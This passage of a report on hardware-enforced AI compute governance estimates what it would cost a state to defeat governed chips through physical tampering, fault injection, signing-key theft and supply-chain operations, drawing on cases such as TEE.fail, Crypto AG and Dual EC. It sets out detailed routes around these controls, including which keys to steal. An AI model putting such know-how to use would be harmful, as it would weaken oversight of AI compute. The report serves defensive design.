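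Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not promise to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel (2025) left its earlier statement unchanged, and AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation. Confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks from its scope, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) points out. That exclusion may be reasonable for chips held by a cloud company with guards and a reputation to protect, but not for a chip that has to withstand attacks by its own owner.

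If a state had 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, and an attack like TEE.fail worked on all of them, one technician spending three minutes per server could finish in 625 hours, or about 16 working weeks. The state could reuse the same $1,000 device on every server.

The attack wouldn't transfer this easily to a well-designed governed chip. The servers had no sealed enclosure, and their memory modules plugged into slots that anybody could reach. A modern AI accelerator's high-bandwidth memory sits in the same package as the processor, so an attacker would first have to get into the package.

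The price of the parts also excludes the cost of the research. AMD credits six people with TEE.fail. If each had worked on it for a year at a full cost of $150,000 (a guess), the labour would have cost $900,000, or 900 times as much as the parts. That is still only 0.03% of the $3 billion in the earlier example.

A successful published attack sets an upper limit on the cost of breaking that device, provided the figure includes labour. A state could do the same work for about the same money, and may know a cheaper way. However, academics have small budgets, so they choose targets they can afford to attack, and they seldom publish their failures. We therefore can't average their costs to estimate the cost of breaking a much harder target.

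### Certified chips and coprocessors

Certification does not rule out cheap attacks either. In *EUCLEAK* (2024), Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab extracted the signing key from a YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to accounts. He needed about $11,000 of equipment and a few minutes of measurements on an opened device. The flaw was in a software library that Infineon supplied with its security chips. It had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels.

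Infineon had already faced a more invasive attack in 2010. Christopher Tarnovsky, an American engineer, spent about six months learning to open one of its security chips for personal computers and read the data inside while the chip was running. Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that few users were at risk because the attack required so much skill. That answer is sensible for people worried about stolen laptops, but less reassuring when a government could hire several people with Tarnovsky's skills.

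Banks protect their most valuable keys with cryptographic coprocessors, which are separate computers inside tamper-responding enclosures. The IBM 4758 was the first to earn the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic equipment. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, at the University of Cambridge, showed how to extract its keys with a $995 circuit board, 20 minutes of access and about two days of computing. They exploited a flaw in the banking software IBM supplied, which the rating did not cover, and never touched the enclosure. The attacker had to be an insider with certain permissions, as the owner of a governed chip would be. IBM fixed the flaw with a software update.

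| Device or attack | Published | Equipment | Time | What the attackers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758 coprocessor | 2001 | $995 board | 20 minutes of access, two days of computing | Encryption keys |
| Infineon chip for PCs | 2010 | Chip laboratory tools | Six months to develop | Data inside the chip |
| YubiKey 5 | 2024 | About $11,000 | Minutes of measurements | Signing key |
| RP2350 | 2025 | From voltage equipment to an ion beam | Up to five months to develop | Stored secret, in part for the ion beam |
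| Battering RAM | 2025 | Under €50 | Not given | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | 2025 | Under $1,000 | 45 minutes | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | Under $1,000 | Three minutes | Attestation keys |

In the table, the times in months are for developing an attack and count toward the one-off cost *F*, while the times in minutes are for repeating a known attack and count toward the cost per chip *c*.

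The highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4, mostly concerns the enclosure. It must surround the device completely and be very likely to detect penetration from any direction, and the device must then immediately erase its unprotected keys. The device must also cope with temperatures and voltages outside its normal range, and the current edition of the standard adds protection against deliberately induced faults. A laboratory checks whether the device meets these requirements, but it doesn't estimate what a breach would cost or spend two years attempting one with a staff of hundreds.

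In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. They wrote that nobody had publicly broken them. This is mildly encouraging, because the devices protect valuable secrets and some capable people have presumably tried to break them. But manufacturers publish little about how the defences work, and few researchers can afford to destroy one coprocessor after another while they learn how to attack them. A state that succeeded would keep quiet so that it could use the attack again.

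Petrie and Aarne therefore conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today. They add that the cost of defeating each further device is hard to estimate. Both statements are expert judgements based on public literature, and no published test of a state's ability supports or contradicts them.

The existing enclosures also protect small devices that use little power. An AI accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so its enclosure has to let air, liquid or heat through without giving an attacker a way in. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists anti-tamper hardware among the unsolved problems. Any estimate of what it would cost to defeat a hardened accelerator will be a guess until somebody builds one and lets a well-funded team attack it.

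Mathematical advances can also weaken certified equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes a 2026 attack, not yet peer reviewed, that researchers tried on Thales Luna security modules. It applies to a basic form of RSA, a widely used signature and encryption method. The attack would reduce the work of breaking a 1,024-bit key from about 2⁸⁰ operations to 2⁶⁵, a factor of more than 30,000, which might put it within reach of a state. The attacker also has to query the key billions of times. An online service would notice and block the queries, but a state could run them on its own device. Designers can counter this threat more easily than a physical attack, because a governed chip can use longer keys or a different method.

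### From one device to thousands

The cost per chip depends mainly on whether the attacker has to repeat the difficult work on every device. Games consoles are useful evidence because their makers also have to protect hardware from its owner. Hobbyists spent about four years trying to read the security chip of the original PlayStation 2 by stripping its packaging, and got only rough results. Engadget's *The original PlayStation 2 security chip has been reverse engineered* reports that a collaborator then found a software flaw that lets a program copy the chip's contents without anyone opening it.

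An attack can also get easier long after its discovery. An attack on the Xbox 360 from 2011 originally needed specialised hardware. Joshua Kennedy, a hobbyist, bought a circuit board for it in 2017 but gave up. In 2026 he completed the attack with the same board and a $4 microcontroller, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller*.

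Its successor, the Xbox One, is one of the best results for defenders. Microsoft launched it in 2013, and nobody publicly defeated its hardware protection until 2026 (Jacobs, *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*). A governed chip that resisted for even a third of that time would probably be obsolete for frontier training before anyone unlocked it. But Microsoft let owners run their own software in a developer mode, which removed one reason to attack the console, and nobody stood to gain billions of dollars by breaking it. Markus Gaasedelen broke the protection by disturbing the supply voltage, using measuring equipment he had built himself. The flaw is in the silicon, so Microsoft can't fix it with an update.

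Research from the Technical University of Berlin shows how little it can take to repeat an attack. Windows computers limit how quickly a thief can guess the owner's PIN, so trying every six-digit combination would take about 19 years. The researchers reduced this to 20 days, according to TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job*. Once they had tuned their equipment, the crucial step of extracting a key from a memory chip took about a second. Adding two digits to the PIN would multiply the number of combinations by 100, raising the maximum time needed from 20 days to about five and a half years. A longer PIN costs the user almost nothing, whereas a better memory chip would require new hardware.

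One attack on certified chips has a published cost per device. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) found that another Infineon software library generated weak RSA keys. They estimated that breaking one 2,048-bit key would take at most $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. At that price, breaking 100,000 keys would cost $2 billion to $4 billion. Such costs would deter most criminals, but the price per key is well below the $207,000 per chip that would stop the state in the earlier example.

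The defence is strongest when the attacker must physically work on each chip. Suppose, using invented numbers, that unlocking one chip takes three days on an ion-beam machine, and that the machine and its operator cost $300 an hour. Unlocking each chip would then cost $21,600, or $2.16 billion for 100,000 chips. To finish in two years, the state would need about 410 machines running day and night, with enough skilled operators for every shift. It would also lose some chips to mistakes.

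A firm would give up at $21,600 per chip, because its limit in the earlier example was $6,800. The state would continue if it could find the machines and operators. Ansari's claim that laboratory attacks do not scale is therefore more convincing about time, equipment and people than about money.

The size of the enclosure also affects the cost per chip. Petrie and Aarne note that designers could protect a whole rack more quickly than each accelerator in it, but an attacker who opens the rack gets everything inside. If breaching a rack of 72 accelerators cost $1 million, the attacker would pay only about $13,900 per chip. The breach would have to cost almost $15 million to reach $207,000 per chip. Smaller enclosures make the attacker repeat more work, but they are harder to design and cool.

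### Ten thousand locks on one chip

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, and stops it when the block's own licence runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of an H100.

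His main attacker is a secret non-state project with $1 billion, which he aims to stop from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. To unlock that many, the project could spend at most $100,000 per chip. At $300 an hour, that buys 333 hours on an ion-beam machine, or two minutes for each of 10,000 blocks on a chip. Stopping the state in the earlier example, at $207,000 per chip, would require each block to take just over four minutes.

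Editing a circuit by hand would almost certainly take longer than that. Petrie points out that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the tiny circuits on a modern AI chip. If each edit took an hour, one chip would cost $3 million. If 99.9% of edits succeeded and a single failure ruined the chip, only about one chip in 22,000 would survive all 10,000 edits. More would survive in practice, because a chip can often work with a few faulty parts switched off, but the attack would still be far too expensive. The proposal therefore works against an attacker who has to edit the blocks one at a time, even if the attacker is a state.

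An attacker would therefore look for a way to avoid editing the blocks one at a time. If all the blocks share a design, a single logical error could open every block on every chip. The Infineon flaws show that such errors can survive years of expert testing. Petrie suggests using several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that an attacker would need to find several flaws. This would help, but each new kind of block would also have to be designed and tested.

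An attacker could also bypass every block by obtaining the secret key that signs the licences. Petrie would divide control of this key among several parties and use different keys for different batches of chips. He would also build the matching public key permanently into the circuit, which would stop an attacker from replacing it but would also stop the manufacturer from replacing it if the secret key leaks. Each batch with its own key would need a slightly different circuit pattern.

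Petrie also argues that glitches are too unreliable for an attacker to disrupt thousands of separate circuits at the right moments. Attacks on simpler chips only partly support this. Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One needed two precisely timed glitches, and Hextree's attack on the RP2350 needed two faults. Raspberry Pi admitted afterwards that it had overestimated how hard it was to produce several faults reliably. Two faults are still far fewer than thousands, and Petrie would vary the timing between blocks to prevent one disturbance from affecting many of them. Experiments are needed to show whether this would work on a real chip.

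Ansari objects that the blocks are physically exposed across the chip, with no single protective boundary. Designers could also put the whole chip in a sealed enclosure, as Petrie suggests, or give each block more defences of its own. Even if these defences made every block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would occupy only about 2.5% of an H100, although fitting them around the other circuits could be difficult.

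Petrie considers defending against a state that attacks openly a more ambitious goal than his main one, partly because a state may know secret weaknesses in the cryptography or may have helped make the chip. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering, the category that includes Petrie's blocks, so there is no attack cost to report. Offering a prize much larger than $20,000 for attacking a test chip with a few hundred blocks would at least show whether one fault can disable many blocks at once.

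## How intelligence agencies get round secure hardware

An attacker with the licence-signing key does not have to cut through 10,000 security blocks. Documented intelligence operations suggest that states often look for ways around such protections, such as buying the manufacturer, opening the parcel on its way to the customer, or stealing the keys from an office computer.

The public cases are a biased sample because they exclude operations that nobody has exposed. They show what states can do and how long an operation can stay hidden, but not how often states try or fail.

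### A manufacturer that the CIA owned

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. American intelligence had an arrangement with its Swedish owner, Boris Hagelin, from the 1950s. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company for about $5.75 million, or somewhat under $50 million in 2026 prices. The agencies rigged its machines so they could read what customers encrypted.

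*How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (Nehring, 2020) reports that more than 120 countries bought the company's equipment, though the Soviet Union and China never did. Sales in 1975 came to 51 million Swiss francs, or about $19 million. The two agencies shared the profits, so the customers were funding the attack on themselves.

Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for most of a year, although he knew nothing about the real owners. Swiss federal police then tried to find out who owned the company but gave up. The BND left the operation in 1993, and the CIA dissolved the company in 2018. In February 2020, fifty years after the purchase, German, American and Swiss journalists published the story, using a leaked CIA history of the operation.

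The evidence is unusually strong. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) obtained the CIA history from Switzerland's intelligence service and interviewed 32 current and former officials. It concluded in *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) that the history was authentic, although often imprecise about Switzerland.

The committee also found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the weakened machines since 1993. Within the service, only the successive heads and at most two other employees knew, according to the translated extracts in *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). They collected technical details so that Switzerland could read the messages too, and did not warn the customers. Intelligence agencies in Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France also exchanged details of the machines with the Germans. An exporter that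 builds secret access into a governed chip should expect other states to find and use it.

Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, whose experts could examine the equipment and influence its design. But another Swiss company, Omnisec, sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies, as the broadcaster SRF reported in 2020. GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary delegation that oversees intelligence, concluded that it would be irresponsible for Switzerland to buy encryption equipment from foreign suppliers. A country that imports governed AI chips may reason the same way.

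### Sixteen typewriters

In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA) found Soviet bugs in sixteen IBM electric typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The first had gone unnoticed since October 1976. The bugs recorded text as secretaries typed it and sent it by radio to a nearby listening post. Even good cipher machines could not protect those documents, because the bugs captured the text before anyone encrypted it.

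The main public account is *Learning from the Enemy*, by the NSA historian Maneki (2012). She thinks Soviet intelligence probably installed the bugs while customs officials had the typewriters. A skilled technician would have needed about half an hour for each one.

American inspectors had missed several clues. In 1978 they found an unexplained antenna in an embassy chimney. A technician examined typewriters the same year but X-rayed only the parts connected to the power supply, because he assumed that a bug would draw electricity from the machine. The bugs then in use ran on batteries. Soviet operators could also switch them off during an inspection, and they hid the transmissions in the frequency band used by Moscow television.

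The search began in 1983, when an allied government told the Americans about a bug in equipment at its own embassy. Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher equipment, identifies the ally as France. The NSA then replaced about ten tonnes of equipment at the American embassy and shipped the old machines home. About 25 people worked six days a week, taking the machines apart and using some 10,000 sheets of X-ray film to compare them with unmodified equipment. Many of them expected to find the bug in cipher equipment, but after several weeks a technician noticed an extra coil in a typewriter.

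The NSA had the sixteen bugged typewriters and worked out in detail how the bugs operated, so there is little doubt about the attack. The damage is much less certain, because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years and the FBI could not establish who had used which typewriter.

For governed chips, the closest parallel to intercepting hardware shipments may be intercepting the inspectors' equipment. A state does not need to intercept chips it already owns, but an inspection agency's cameras, test instruments and replacement parts would have to pass through its customs.

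### Parcels opened on the way

The United States has used the same method. NSA's *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in the agency's internal newsletter, describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to foreign targets. They took the equipment to a secret location, installed "beacon" implants that would later contact the agency, repacked everything and sent it on. The article's example is equipment for Syria's state telecommunications company.

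The public learned of this in May 2014 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which included photographs of NSA employees opening a box from Cisco, the American network equipment company. A longer version of the leaked material, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception*, describes one implant that contacted the agency after several months and gave it more access than it had hoped.

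The newsletter article is good evidence that the practice existed, because in it the agency's own staff describe their work to colleagues. It does not give the number of shipments they opened or how long most implants survived. Cisco replied in *Customer Recommendations* that the article identified no specific products, techniques or new vulnerabilities. The company later began shipping some equipment to addresses unconnected with the real customer.

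According to The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), the NSA has its own human agents to support its electronic spying, and it works with the CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon on clandestine operations. A state that wants a chip company's signing key could find it easier to recruit an employee than to break into the company's network.

### The missing Supermicro chip

In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had hidden tiny chips on server motherboards made for the American company Supermicro. The servers had supposedly reached about 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. If this were true, it would be the best precedent for a state tampering with computer hardware at the factory.

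Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's 2018 report that China had planted chips on Supermicro server boards. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also denied it, as the cryptographer Bruce Schneier noted in Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018). Schneier thought the attack plausible but did not believe the story. He argued that if thousands of boards contained an extra chip, somebody would have published a photograph of one. He also thought China had easier and less obvious ways to get the same access. Krebs on Security (2018) found no corroborating accounts at the time.

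Bloomberg stood by its reporting. A 2021 follow-up drew on 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials and described an FBI investigation that began around 2012, according to Schneier on Security's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*. The investigation is evidence that officials were suspicious, but their suspicions may have been wrong.

The Intercept's *Everybody Does It* calls the Supermicro story highly disputed but adds that classified documents show that the general danger is real. No one has publicly produced a compromised board in the years since, so Supermicro is not an established case. A government that accused another of tampering with AI chips would face the same doubts unless it let outside experts examine one of the chips.

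### Keys stolen from the companies that held them

The 2011 attack on RSA shows that the device itself may matter little. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. A token calculates each code from the time and a secret number called a seed. The customer's server needs the same seed to check the code, and RSA kept copies of the seeds.

In March 2011 attackers emailed an infected spreadsheet to a few RSA employees, worked their way through the company's network and stole information about its tokens without having to open one. RSA noticed the intrusion while it was under way and disclosed it that month. In June it confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, an American weapons maker. In 2012 the head of the NSA publicly blamed China for the theft.

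Mobile phones depend on similar shared secrets. Each SIM card contains a key, and the phone company keeps a copy. In February 2015 The Intercept reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ had broken into Gemalto, the world's largest SIM manufacturer, in 2010 and 2011. The agencies had reportedly searched employees' communications for keys that manufacturers were sending to phone companies.

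Gemalto responded within a week that the two agencies had probably attacked it, but that they had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It also said that by 2010 it was using a secure transfer system with most customers. Outside researchers doubted that a company could rule out a large theft after such a brief investigation. The intrusion is therefore fairly well supported, but the number of stolen keys is uncertain. Gemalto had detected some of the attacks at the time but apparently learned who was behind them from journalists, about five years later.

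In 2023 a group that Microsoft and the US government link to China used a single signing key to forge the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read emails at 22 organisations, including the emails of the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador in Beijing. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should already have retired it. A separate software error meant that the key also worked for business and government accounts.

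The spying lasted about a month before the State Department noticed unusual entries in its logs, which it could see because it paid for more expensive logging. Microsoft first suggested that the key had leaked through a file saved after a computer crash, then admitted that it had found no such file containing the key. The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

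### A weakness in a standard

A state can also try to influence the mathematics that everybody uses. Dual EC is a method for generating the random numbers from which computers make encryption keys. The US standards agency NIST approved it in 2006. It uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and works roughly like this:

1. The generator holds a secret number *s*.
2. It calculates *sQ* and publishes most of the result as its random output.
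3. It calculates *sP* and uses the result as its next secret number.

If whoever chose the points knows a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*, they can multiply the output *sQ* by *e* to get *esQ* = *sP*, which is the generator's next secret. They can then predict all later output. The generator drops a few digits from each output, but an attacker can try the roughly 65,000 possibilities on an ordinary computer.

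Two Microsoft researchers pointed this out in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on Snowden's documents indicated that the NSA had deliberately promoted a weak standard, and NIST withdrew Dual EC in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows *e*, but the circumstantial evidence is strong.

Juniper, another American network company, used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own choice of *Q*. A second generator was supposed to hide Dual EC's output, but a programming error left it exposed. In 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one, presumably to decrypt customers' traffic. Juniper discovered the change in December 2015, and independent researchers confirmed it by comparing versions of the software. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that a Chinese group was responsible, but this is less certain than the sabotage itself.

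The structure for a back door was already there, so the intruder took control of it by changing one number instead of designing a new one.

| Case | What attackers compromised | Time before exposure | How it came to light | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Manufacturer and its designs | 50 years | Leaked CIA history | Very strong |
| Embassy typewriters | Machines in transit | Almost 8 years | Ally's tip, then X-rays | Strong on method, weak on damage |
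| NSA interception | Network equipment in transit | At least 4 years | Snowden documents | Strong that it happened, weak on scale |
| Supermicro | Motherboards, allegedly | Not established | Anonymous sources | Weak |
| RSA SecurID | Information about login tokens | Days or weeks | Company noticed | Strong |
| Gemalto | SIM keys, reportedly | About 5 years | Snowden documents | Fair on intrusion, weak on scale |
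| Juniper | Random number generator | Over 3 years | Company's code review | Strong on sabotage, weaker on culprit |
| Storm-0558 | Microsoft signing key | About a month of spying; date of theft unknown | Customer's logs | Strong, except on how the key leaked |

### Recent failures of chip keys

Researchers and hobbyists have found comparable weaknesses in chips since 2025. No state is known to have caused these, but a state could have exploited them.

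In early 2025 a team at Google showed that it could write its own microcode for AMD processors. Microcode is the lowest level of updatable instructions in a processor, and AMD's chips are supposed to accept only microcode signed by AMD. The signature check relied on a function that is secure only if its key is secret, but every chip contained the same key, which was an example printed in a public NIST document. AMD released a fix for the flaw, which affected several generations of processors and undermined the confidential computing features described earlier.

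In July 2025 the Polish company Security Explorations reported that it had extracted a private key from an eSIM, a programmable chip that does the job of a SIM card. The eSIM used software from the company Kigen. The key belonged to a certificate that the whole phone industry trusted, so after physically breaking into one chip, the researchers could download other companies' subscriber profiles in readable form.

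Around New Year 2026, hackers published what appeared to be keys from the permanent start-up memory of Sony's PlayStation 5. Such keys let people decrypt and study the first software the console runs, but not sign new software. Sony cannot change the keys in consoles it has already sold, because they are part of the silicon.

### Where a governed chip is exposed

The manufacturer's firmware-signing key is probably the most valuable target. An attacker who had it could sign firmware that ignores licences and under-reports training, and Secure Boot would accept that firmware on every chip that checks firmware against that key. The key that signs operating licences is almost as useful, because its holder could issue unlimited licences without changing the firmware.

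Either theft would be a class break, with almost no extra cost per chip. The RSA break-in started with an email, and buying all of Crypto AG cost less than a fiftieth of the $3 billion assumed in the earlier example for developing an attack. Stealing a well-guarded signing key would presumably cost more than stealing RSA's seeds, but nothing in these cases suggests it would cost billions.

A stolen key also leaves no physical mark on the chip. The chip checks signatures mathematically, and a thief with the private key can produce signatures as valid as the manufacturer's. Nobody has to tamper with the device, so the enclosure stays sealed and the sensors detect nothing. An inspector could find the forgery only by checking records, for example by spotting a licence serial number that the issuer never used.

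An attacker may not need a copy of the signing key. Companies often keep signing keys in a protected module that never releases them, but someone who controls the computer connected to the module can use it to sign a malicious file. In 2020 Russian intelligence inserted code into updates for network software made by the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds signed the altered updates itself, and about 18,000 customers received them.

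Device keys identify individual chips. Ansari describes how Nvidia's H100 relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses into each chip. If a factory generates such keys on a computer and then copies them into the chips, the computer briefly holds the keys for the whole production run. A thief who copied them could sign false reports for any of those chips, but could not necessarily unlock the compute, which depends on the firmware and licences.

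Design tools and packaging offer less direct routes. Engineers use software from a few companies to turn a written design into the layout of billions of transistors, so a compromised tool could add a flaw after reviewers had approved the design. Packaging plants, often in a different country, join the processor to its memory, and an attacker could substitute a component there. The disputed Supermicro story is the best-known claim of such a factory attack. The confirmed cases involved easier access, so a state would probably try the keys and the update system first.

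States appear to be interested in chip companies. The Dutch newspaper *NRC* reported in 2023 that hackers linked to China had spent more than two years inside the network of NXP, a Dutch maker of secure chips, looking for designs. NXP said the theft had caused no material damage. Reuters reported in July 2025 that several Chinese-linked groups had targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry that spring. Stolen designs could show an attacker where to look for weaknesses, though they would not unlock a chip by themselves.

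### Splitting the power to sign

The most direct defence is to prevent any organisation from signing alone. Cryptographers can split a key among several holders so that a minimum number must cooperate to produce a signature, and the complete key never has to exist in one place.

Suppose five organisations hold shares and any three can sign. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each one, its chance of compromising at least three is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single holder.

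An attacker is much more likely to succeed if it is one of the signatories. A state that already controls two of the five shares needs only one more, and its chance of success rises to 27%. Under an agreement between two blocs, each bloc could hold three shares, and every licence could require signatures from at least two holders on each side. An attacker from one bloc would then have to compromise two of the other bloc's three organisations, and its chance of success would be 2.8%. But either bloc could block every licence, including those for its rival's chips, by refusing to sign.

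The real odds would also be worse if the holders used the same equipment or software, because one flaw could expose several shares. Several signatures are no better than one if nobody checks the file before signing, so each holder would need to build the firmware independently from the published code and confirm that it gets an identical file.

Ansari found no prototype that lets several parties jointly approve training runs. Designers still have to decide who the signatories are and what happens when one does not answer. Splitting a signing key is easier, because companies already do it, but it raises much the same political questions.

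### Keys that never leave the chip

RSA and the phone companies had to keep copies of their secrets because both ends of each system used the same secret. A governed chip can instead generate its own private key from physical randomness and release only the matching public key, so there is no central file of private keys to steal. The manufacturer records the public key in a register.

The manufacturer still has to certify that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. A thief who stole the certification key could certify chips that do not exist. A verifier can catch this by checking every chip against the register, unless the thief can also alter the register. The random number generator also has to be sound, and Dual EC shows that this is not a safe assumption.

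Designers can also protect reports against stolen firmware keys. In a method called DICE, the chip calculates its reporting key partly from a fingerprint of the firmware it has loaded. Forged firmware produces a different key even if it has a valid signature, so the verifier detects it. This would expose an owner who sends false reports, but it would not deter one who has stopped reporting altogether.

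### Open designs and chips cut open

Only buyers with experts as well placed as Switzerland's could see how Crypto AG's machines worked. Aarne and Petrie therefore favour open designs for governed chips and point to OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open-source projects for security processors. They argue that secrecy would achieve little, because the main attackers would be the states taking part, which would know how the system works anyway.

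Publishing a design is not enough to secure it. Dual EC was public, and researchers identified the danger a year after NIST approved it, but companies went on using it. Reviewers could see the two points but not how they were chosen. Aarne and Petrie want rival states to design the chip together and justify each choice in detail, which would make an unexplained constant like *Q* much harder to slip in. They think the enclosure may need joint design most, because hardware security is a less established science and harder to verify mathematically.

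Somebody must also check that the factory built the published design. The random testing described earlier, of one finished chip in every thousand, is much weaker against small batches, with only about a 10% chance of picking a chip from a compromised batch of 100. For a production run of 5 million chips, it would also use up 5,000 chips, worth $150 million at an assumed $30,000 each, plus laboratory costs.

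Aarne and Petrie also propose sending chips to randomly chosen test centres and customers, so that an attacker could not steer a compromised batch to a particular buyer. They suggest rewarding intelligence agencies for breaking the production process during authorised tests. They think that with such measures production would probably not be the weakest link, which seems reasonable. The thefts from RSA and Microsoft suggest that the weakest link might be an ordinary corporate network.

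Finding a change under the microscope is also difficult. In 2023 a German team led by Endres Puschner compared images of four chips with design files that colleagues had secretly altered. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three it missed were on the most advanced of the four chips, made with 28-nanometre technology. Leading AI chips have far smaller features and tens of billions of transistors. Ansari cites an assessment that the highest levels of AI auditing, which would include destroying hardware samples, are not yet feasible.

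Even perfect imaging would not reveal a stolen key, because the chip would match its design exactly. Careful inspection can also fail because the technician looks in the wrong place, as happened in the 1978 typewriter inspection.

### Replacing a key after a leak

After the theft, RSA offered to replace SecurID tokens for many of its customers. About 40 million tokens were in use, and RSA's owner, EMC, set aside $66 million for the response. Microsoft could block its stolen key quickly because it owned the servers that accepted the key.

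A governed chip sits in someone else's building, and if its public key is fixed in permanent memory, nobody can change that key. Designers can include several keys and a way to retire each one, but like any other patch, this protects only new chips and those whose owners accept updates.

Replacing security certificates on computers takes years, even when the change is planned and the owners are willing. The certificates Microsoft issued in 2011 to control which software can start a Windows computer began to expire in June 2026. Microsoft had created replacements in 2023, but it needed computer makers and customers to help install them on machines of many ages.

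A careful thief may leave no sign of having stolen a signing key, so manufacturers should change keys on a schedule instead of waiting for evidence of a leak. Suppose a state bought 100,000 chips at a steady rate over two years, and the manufacturer introduced a new key every three months. Each key would control 12,500 of the state's chips, and a thief would need all eight keys to unlock the whole fleet. This would help only if the manufacturer stored the keys separately, because a single break-in could expose all eight if they were on the same network.

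## Nuclear safeguards as a model: quantities, deadlines and detection odds

A state that steals a signing key or opens an enclosure gains little until it has trained a model on the unlocked chips. Training takes time, which other states could use to find out and respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has relied on a similar delay since its first inspection in 1962. Its inspectors try to detect the removal of uranium or plutonium early enough that other governments would know before the material became a bomb. They do not guard the material and could not stop a government from driving it out of a power station.

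In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) expects the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material, but considers the strength of this effect essentially impossible to quantify. The glossary does give figures for how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should detect the loss, and how likely they should be to detect it.

### How much, how soon and how surely

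A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material with which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. For uranium with less than 20% uranium-235, which a state would have to enrich further, it is 75 kilograms of the isotope, or about 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The figures allow for material lost during processing.

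Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA makes its estimates deliberately pessimistic by assuming that the factories already exist, the staff have practised with harmless substitutes, and every non-nuclear part is ready.

The timeliness goal is how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, detection time should roughly match conversion time. The last column below lists the glossary's goals. Inspectors can take longer in a state where they have concluded that nothing is hidden.

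| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as pure compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

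For metal, the detection goal only loosely matches the time needed to make a weapon, since a state could finish the metal parts in ten days and the goal allows a month to detect the diversion. The rules let inspectors continuously check plants that handle large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors notice a diversion if one has happened. The IAEA plans for 90%, 50% or 20%, depending on the case. It also limits false alarms, usually to 5% or less, because each one starts an investigation of a state that may have done nothing.

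Suppose a store holds 1,000 identical cans, each with 250 grams of plutonium. A state would have to empty 32 of them to get 8 kilograms. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of those 32, inspectors must open about 70 cans at random. Under the timeliness goal, they would repeat this every month. Opening seven cans gives a 20% chance. Even a 20% chance each month could worry a government that expected to be caught only once in a lifetime.

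### A significant quantity of compute

For chips, the equivalent amount depends on which training run the parties consider dangerous. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as Ansari notes. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a format commonly used for training, and perhaps reaches 40% of that in practice. At that lower rate, one chip would perform about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. If an agreement forbade secret runs of 10²⁶ operations, a state would need about 32,000 chips to complete a forbidden run in that time.

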